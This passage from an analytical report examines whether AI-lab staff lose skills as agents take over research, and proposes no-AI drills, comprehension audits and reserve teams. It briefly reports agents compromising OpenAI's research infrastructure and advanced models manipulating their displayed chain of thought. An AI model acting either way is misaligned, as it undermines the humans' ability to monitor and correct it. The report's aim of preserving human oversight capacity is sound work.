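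Quiz scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who let it write everything averaged less than 40 percent, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, averaged at least 65 percent. Participants chose their own approach, so the second group may have just been more curious. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it didn't test long-term retention, and learning one library is very different from learning to manage a training run. Still, the study is good evidence that newcomers can finish a task with AI help and learn less than they would have without it.

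The best-known evidence about experts comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. At the end of 2021, the centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors used it on some dates but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The confidence interval for this six-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 points.

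This result may not mean the doctors had lost a skill. They were switching between working with and without AI, and may have watched the screen less closely when AI wasn't marking it, a habit they could probably correct quickly. The study also compared different patients at different times, with no control group of doctors who had never used AI. Examinations with AI found adenomas in only about 25 percent of patients, a lower rate than doctors had achieved without AI before it was introduced, so something else, such as the mix of patients or the workload, may also have changed.

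If the doctors did get worse, they did so within three months at a task they performed constantly. AI researchers rescue failed training runs much less often, so a similar decline could take years to show up in their results.

### Fewer places for beginners

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been giving a smaller share of its technical jobs to junior staff. Since early 2025, the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 percent, and the junior share of technical staff from 21 to 14 percent, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. In an April 2026 company survey, about one in three machine learning managers and one in five software engineering managers said AI had reduced their hiring.

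However, the company grew so fast that it probably has more junior technical staff than before. According to figures in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the technical share of its workforce fell from 61 to 56 percent over a year. Combining these shares with the total headcount gives roughly 120 junior technical employees at the end of 2024 and more than 400 in September 2026. There are also about six senior colleagues for each junior one, up from four.

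Anthropic therefore has enough potential teachers, but they may not have enough time. By August, agents in its research groups were working 19 hours for every human hour, and Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck.

Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise. A company can hire people who already have good judgment, but many of them developed it in junior jobs elsewhere. If all AI companies hire this way, they will eventually run short of such people, much as nuclear plants did after years without recruiting.

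Young workers are also falling behind in other industries. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In March, Massenkoff and McCrory, two Anthropic economists who worked on the hiring report, had found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations but tentative evidence of slower hiring at the same ages, according to TechInformed.

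AI may not be the only cause. Many of the jobs exposed to AI are also jobs people can do from home, and employers may avoid hiring beginners for remote teams because training them at a distance is hard. The Stanford group's original 2025 study found a similar pattern in jobs that people can't do remotely, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The right remedy depends on the cause, but beginners miss the training either way. These figures cover occupations such as software development and customer service across the United States, so they are only indirect evidence about the few companies that build frontier models.

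### Are people gaining higher-level skills instead?

Some engineers see the change as a kind of promotion. Engineers at Anthropic described becoming leaders and managers of agents, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Programmers went through a similar change when compilers began translating programs into machine instructions. Most stopped writing those instructions themselves and built much larger systems, and few people regret it.

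Researchers may also be getting more practice at judging ideas. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although its computing capacity had grown too. If judgment comes from seeing how ideas turn out, a researcher who sees five results in a week should learn faster than one who spends the week getting a single experiment to run.

The comparison with compilers only partly holds, because compilers are so reliable that programmers rarely need to check their output, whereas OpenAI's researchers often have to step in during an agent's longer tasks. To do that well, they need to understand the work at the level where it went wrong. People at Anthropic usually start with tasks that someone else has specified. With experience, they design their own approaches, and only the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. If agents do the early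 tasks, newcomers will need another way to develop the judgment that the senior jobs require.

Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, and treats this as a sign that Claude's code is getting better. But corrections and takeovers would also become less frequent if people had become worse at noticing mistakes. A company could tell these explanations apart by planting known errors in AI agents' work and counting how many its reviewers catch each year.

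A test without AI would help show whether people are losing skills or exchanging them for better ones. Suppose a company gave its staff the records of a failed training run and asked what had gone wrong and what to try next. People who had moved on to higher-level work might be slow to find the exact fault, but they should recognize the kind of problem and choose good experiments. People who were losing their skills would do worse at both. The company should also compare recent recruits with earlier ones who had the same amount of experience when they took the test. This requires testing the earlier recruits before they get out of practice.

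*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of how far AI has taken over research and how well people can oversee it. One of these measures is how researchers spend their time. A company could use such records to identify which skills its researchers still practice, then test them on the ones they have stopped using.

### What OpenAI's pauses could reveal

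When a company suddenly loses access to its best agents, it gets an unplanned test of how well its staff can work without them. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI's researchers were able to switch to other models, however. After the company restricted its new Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Increased use of other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

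OpenAI announced a wider pause in late September. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Agents need tools to run code and edit files, so researchers presumably had to use older models or do more of the work themselves.

*Research acceleration* came out on September 6, before this pause, but OpenAI could extend the paper's charts to cover it. If researchers went back to asking colleagues for help, and those colleagues took longer to solve problems than they had in early 2025, that would suggest a loss of skill. A small number of requests would be harder to interpret, because a company that has stopped training has fewer failed runs to ask about. The best evidence would come from comparing faults that staff had to fix without agents during the pause with similar faults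 that people fixed before they had agents.

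## What would keep people able to run AI development?

An AI company cannot keep every skill its staff have had, and it would waste money trying. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), information scientist Kevin Crowston hopes that people who know about skill loss will think about which skills they want to keep and which they would hand to AI. A company has to make the same choice. "Able to run AI development" is too vague a goal to test. A testable goal states who must be able to do what, without which AI systems, how well, and after how much notice.

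### Which work, and without which AI?

"Without AI" could mean several things. After an incident, a company might withdraw its newest model and keep the older ones, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. It might stop every agent that can run code but still let staff ask a chatbot questions. Only a worse problem would take away all its models at once, such as a flaw shared by the whole family or an attack on the computers that run them. Losing only the newest model is the most likely case and the cheapest to prepare for, but that preparation would not help much if the older models had the same flaw.

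A laboratory might write a specification like this one, in which all the figures are invented.

| Work | Who must do what | Without | How well | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing systems | On-call engineers restore a failed service, undo a bad update or shut a model down | Any AI | Within four hours, with all safeguards working | None |
| Training a known model again | A team of 30 repeats a documented training run on today's machines | AI agents; an older chatbot may answer questions | Test scores within a set margin of the original model's | One month |
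| Doing new research | Researchers choose a question, design experiments and judge the results | The newest models | Blind reviewers rate the work as highly as research from before agents | Three months |

The company can test the first kind of work with a drill. Testing the second takes longer, but the original model's scores provide a clear standard. Changes in chips and software libraries will also make a run harder to repeat. The Fogbank records left out an impurity that the process needed. This suggests that a training run could similarly depend on a quirk in the old data-cleaning code that nobody considered part of the method.

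Practicing on a smaller model would cost less, but it would leave out some of the difficulty, such as frequent hardware failures. The team that trained K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, used 480 processors and had hardware trouble almost every week, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). Because the processors worked in step, one failure stopped the entire job. A practice run on eight processors might finish without a failure, in which case trainees would not learn how to handle one.

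The ability to do new research is the hardest to test. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that success in such work is often not immediately clear, and that researchers have to backtrack or try unusual approaches. Agents do better on narrow tasks with checkable results, so people are probably losing practice first at running and retraining systems, which are also the skills a company can test most cheaply. Companies may not have much longer to set a baseline for people's research skills, since OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

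### Finding the skills that few people hold

The nuclear industry uses risk scores to rank jobs. An AI laboratory would do better to rank skills, and to include how many people have recently used each skill without AI, which the nuclear scores leave out.

Suppose 12 employees have each diagnosed a training run that went wrong for no obvious reason. Four have since left, and five of the others have used an agent for every such problem since early 2025. A list of experts would include eight people, none of them near retirement, but only three still diagnose such problems themselves. If two of those three work on the same team, a rival could hire both in a week.

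AI companies have better records for this purpose than a power plant does. Saved conversations with agents show who asked for help and how much of the work the agent did, and the time-use records that Chan and colleagues propose would add to them. Since these records show who has practiced but not who is still good at the job, managers should use them to decide whom to test. Staff may resent being scored from their conversations, and the company would probably have to reassure them, as TVA did when it asked about retirement dates.

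### Interviews and logs after hard failures

The critical decision method suits failed training runs well. For example, an engineer might find the loss climbing, go back to an earlier copy of the model, and skip a batch of data instead of reducing the size of the model's learning steps. The log will record what she did, but an interviewer who sees her that week can ask what made her suspect the data, what else she considered, and what a new colleague would have tried.

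The laboratory can then check her answers against charts and time-stamped messages, which the interviewers of fire commanders did not have. These records partly make up for the method's reliance on memory. But if an agent found the fault and the engineer only approved the fix, she will have little to tell. The laboratory would do better to give her the records of the next failure before the agent sees them, and interview her about that failure.

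Public training records give an idea of how much a team can write down. The best known is the 114-page logbook that on-call engineers kept while Meta trained OPT-175B in late 2021. Meta AI released the model with all its development notes, partly to disclose how much human work the training had taken. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood calculates that the training job was running for only 52 to 59 percent of that time. Some of the engineers' fixes were simple enough to copy. Early in the run, according to *OPT*, the team made training more stable by lowering the limit on the size of each correction to the model from 1.0 to 0.3.

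A reader can copy that number but still has to recognize when a run needs it, and one log may contain few examples to learn from. The team that trained BLOOM, an open multilingual model, published a report of every problem it met, but *BLOOM* (2022) mentions only one sudden rise in the loss, from which the model quickly recovered. Someone who studied only that report would learn more about replacing processors than about rescuing a run, so a company should collect records of failures from many runs.

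Complete logbooks remain unusual. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of AI models, notes that earlier projects had released them only "on rare occasions." The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes more than most developers about its OLMo models, including training data, code and copies of the models saved during training. An outside team could use these to repeat part of a run and compare its results with the original at several points, which is close to the second test in the specification.

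Guides fill in some of what research papers omit. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) covers the debugging sessions and loss spikes that published reports leave out. It also describes a subtle bug in how the team had split the model across processors. Tunstall says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper." Hugging Face had earlier published a manual of nearly 100 pages based on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 processors, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*.

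The newest of these materials is an August 2026 course, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), which taught people at Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, how to start a training run and keep it going. Foreman planned about 30 minutes for starting the run and 60 for preventing crashes from wasting it. Scientists outside the leading companies can therefore learn the basics from public sources. But a frontier company keeps its own methods secret and its runs are much larger, so it can't count on outsiders to preserve its knowledge.

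NASA's managers rarely found what they needed in their database, and AI engineers may be no more willing to search an old log. A laboratory could instead connect the log to its alarms. When the loss rises, the on-call engineer would see the three most similar cases, with the reasons colleagues gave for their actions. This remedy is an inference from NASA's experience, and a laboratory would have to test whether engineers read the cases.

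### Teaching newcomers

An archive of failures is most useful to someone who has already handled a few, so newcomers also need practice. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes making the reproduction of known results a core part of research training, even when a model has already predicted the outcome. The paper compares this to schools that kept teaching arithmetic after calculators arrived. In an AI laboratory, a newcomer could retrain a small model from an earlier generation with an experienced colleague nearby. The colleague would plant a fault, such as a corrupted batch of data, and the newcomer would ask the colleague for help instead of an AI agent.

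*The Research Guide* (2026) proposes making this kind of mentoring a profession, and argues that AI makes this feasible by taking over routine work and freeing people to teach. Anthropic's experience does not support that argument so far. Its employees spend 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago, partly to confirm decisions that one person used to make alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). The time agents save apparently goes into supervising more agents, so managers would have to set aside time for teaching.

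### Regular work without AI

Some people already practice working without AI by choice. In Anthropic's December 2025 survey, one engineer said they occasionally solve problems without Claude, even when Claude could do it, because "it helps me keep myself sharp." An Anthropic engineer in TechRadar's *'Skills you stop exercising are going to go away'* warns against "cognitive surrender" to AI.

When practice is voluntary, people tend to pick problems they enjoy and have time for. Few would choose to spend an afternoon finding out why one processor in thousands is returning slightly wrong numbers, so a company that wants to preserve specific skills has to set the exercises. It could turn the diagnosis test suggested in the previous section into a monthly exercise, with half a day for each failure, and compare the scores from year to year.

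Chan and colleagues have proposed a more rigorous version, a measure that would compare human-only, AI-only and mixed teams on the same AI research tasks. They intend it to track what AI can do, but a company that kept the human-only results and repeated the comparison with similar tasks each year would also learn whether its people were getting worse.

### What one plan would cost

Suppose a laboratory asks 200 technical staff to spend 5 percent of their time on these measures. That equals ten full-time posts (200 × 0.05). In a working year of 46 40-hour weeks, each person would contribute 92 hours, which the laboratory might divide as follows.

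| Activity | Hours per person per year |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing a saved failure without AI, half a day each month | 48 |
| Helping to retrain a small known model, three days a year | 24 |
| Paired work, as teacher or learner | 12 |
| Interviews and log entries | 8 |
| Total | 92 |

If each post costs $1 million a year with overheads, the staff time comes to $10 million. The computing could cost much less. A week on 480 processors, the number K2's developers used, is 80,640 processor-hours, or about $240,000 at $3 an hour. The $1 million and $3 figures are assumptions, not prices from a real laboratory.

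Delay may be a bigger problem than either. TechRadar reports that in interactive sessions at Anthropic, Claude spends around 80 percent of the time waiting for a person to respond. If people limit how fast the work goes, taking away 5 percent of their time could slow the laboratory by about 5 percent, or 18 days a year.

Relearning the work later might take less labor than staying in practice, as with the imaginary factory in the forgetting model. The reason for the plan is therefore the harm that could follow if people could not step in quickly. Nobody has measured how fast these skills fade, and half a day a month is a guess that the first year's scores should help to correct.

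### What laboratories, researchers and governments have done

Very little of this is formal policy. In December 2025, Anthropic said it would discuss professional development with its staff and expected to share "more concrete plans" in 2026. According to Infobae, its October 2026 workforce report describes an early-warning system that identifies jobs automation may affect, and a preference for reassigning employees over dismissing them. These steps could protect employees and still leave the company less able to work unaided, because engineers who move to new jobs stop practicing their old ones.

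The most detailed proposal comes from Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Independent auditors would pick a piece of recent work, such as a change to a training recipe, and spend up to about 90 minutes questioning the people responsible for it. Those people could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. At least one of them would have to explain each important part of the design, the code and the reasons for key decisions. They would not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field fully can.

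If the team failed, the company would have to stop developing the work and hold back any release that depended on it until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. The proposal would also give colleagues who continue to build on an important system after an expert leaves about two months to show that they understand it, a deadline that most retention programs lack.

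Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits a company would need to find at least one failure. If a share f of its projects would fail, n audits have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of finding one. A 99 percent chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if one in 20 would. Finding one failure would show that a problem exists but not how common it is, so it would take many more audits to tell whether understanding was declining.

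Bodkin and colleagues' evidence that people are paying less attention comes from open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per line of code fell by more than half, while the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. This suggests that reviewers were commenting about as much as before but had far more to read. The researchers acknowledge that comments are only a rough sign of attention.

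Nobody has tried the audits. A pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, less than 1 percent of the staff hours in the 92-hour plan. But the audits would test only whether people can supervise AI. An engineer who had carefully read an agent's code could explain it well and still be unable to write or repair it alone, so a laboratory would still need exercises without AI to learn whether people could take over from it.

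Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for overseeing frontier AI that makes further development depend on proof that the responsible people understand it. They also report that no frontier laboratory publishes measures of how well people understand its agents' work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to employees', but neither has agreed to let the evaluators test its staff.

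The cited government rules also don't ensure that people stay able to run AI development. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what they can and cannot do, but it specifies little about how much those people must know. In 2026, US bank regulators revised their guidance on managing the risks of models but excluded generative AI. The US government does license nuclear reactor operators individually, after an examination. This suggests it could license the people who supervise the largest training runs in the same way, though examiners would first need agreed answers, and the methods of AI development are much less settled than those of running a reactor.

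### Could AI hold the memory instead?

An AI system can read every log and conversation a company has saved, and it can find an old case even if the engineer describes it in different words from the record. Keyword searches could not do that for NASA or for Sandia's weapons engineers. The system also remains available after engineers retire. For everyday work, it will probably be a better archive than anything people could build by hand.

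An AI's memory would be an odd backup for the loss of AI. The company would at least need plain copies of the important records that people could read without a model. It also can't assume that the AI's memory is complete. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, one engineer said that a lot of what they knew about their team's code was not available to Claude by default. Later models have more access to such context, but an agent still can't remember something that nobody wrote down or said in its presence.

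The other difficulty is trusting an AI's explanations of what it did. Companies check a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that this check is becoming less reliable. Advanced models can manipulate the reasoning they display, and can sometimes complete complicated tasks without writing any. So the reason an agent gives for fixing a training run in a certain way may not be the real one, and someone has to know enough to notice. AI can replace much of the archive, but people still need practice doing the work.

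### Will the skills be out of date within months?

AI development methods change quickly. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a group whose developers took turns on call in 2023 to restart failed training jobs by hand. Within about a month they had improved their software, and their next large model lost much less work to restarts. Anyone who had spent that month perfecting the manual procedure would have wasted some of the effort.

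The underlying problems have lasted longer. The 2021 logbook records engineers going back to saved copies after processors failed, and Foreman was still teaching people to handle such failures in 2026. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, someone replying for the playbook's writers expected it to stay relevant as long as developers use the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. A laboratory can reduce the risk by practicing on last year's model instead of one from 2022, and by dropping exercises on tools it no longer owns.

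Some engineers make a more radical objection. One told Anthropic that worrying about getting "rusty" assumes that coding will go back to the way it was, which they doubted. Another admitted to losing skills but said the skills could come back if needed. The first engineer may well be right about normal times, but the exercises are for abnormal times, and OpenAI had several in 2026. The second could be right about a skill if there are months to relearn it. The company can find out by timing a few volunteers as they regain it.

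### Would competitors pull ahead?

A laboratory that spent 18 days a year on the exercises while its rivals spent none would have a strong reason to cut them in a busy quarter. Bodkin and colleagues expect similar pressure on their audits. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues that there is no conflict, because companies will make faster and safer progress by building AI to work with human researchers than to replace them. This is a prediction, however, and companies that automate more are currently reporting large gains in output.

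A rule that applied to all developers would remove most of the disadvantage. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduces a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers include chief scientists or co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Required practice could be one such tool, and regulators could verify it more easily than many others because they could watch the exercise.

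Practice at working without agents also has some competitive value. A company whose staff can do this loses less when it has to withdraw a model, and its managers may be more willing to withdraw one. It could also keep developing AI during a pause on agents that was meant to slow everyone down. Regulators who wanted to stop development altogether would therefore have to restrict computing power as well as agents.

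### Would a small reserve team be enough?

The laboratory could instead use the same ten posts to employ a permanent team that worked without AI all year. Each member would get about 1,840 hours of practice instead of 92, and the other 190 people could work without interruption. The Chiles Commission recommended a reserve of former weapons workers for similar reasons, and Britain's submarine builders depended on an American company that had stayed in practice. A reserve team is probably the better choice for restoring services and retraining a known model.

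But its members would gradually know less about the systems their colleagues were building. Staff at Y-12 ran a pilot plant for several years and still could not make good Fogbank in the full-scale factory. This is again an inference, but if the comparison holds, ten people who had retrained small models would struggle with a frontier run they had never worked on. They also couldn't check the daily output of 190 colleagues, and ambitious researchers might avoid a team that used last year's methods.

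Rotation would solve part of this. If people joined the team for three months each, 40 could serve each year, and all 200 would have a turn every five years. That is probably too long between turns, since people in studies of physical skills lost everything they had gained from initial training within about half that time. The laboratory could instead fill five of the ten posts with full-time reserve staff and use the time from the other five to give everyone else roughly the monthly half-day. The five would run and score the exercises and lead the annual retraining, and everyone else would at least have met the reserve team before they needed it.
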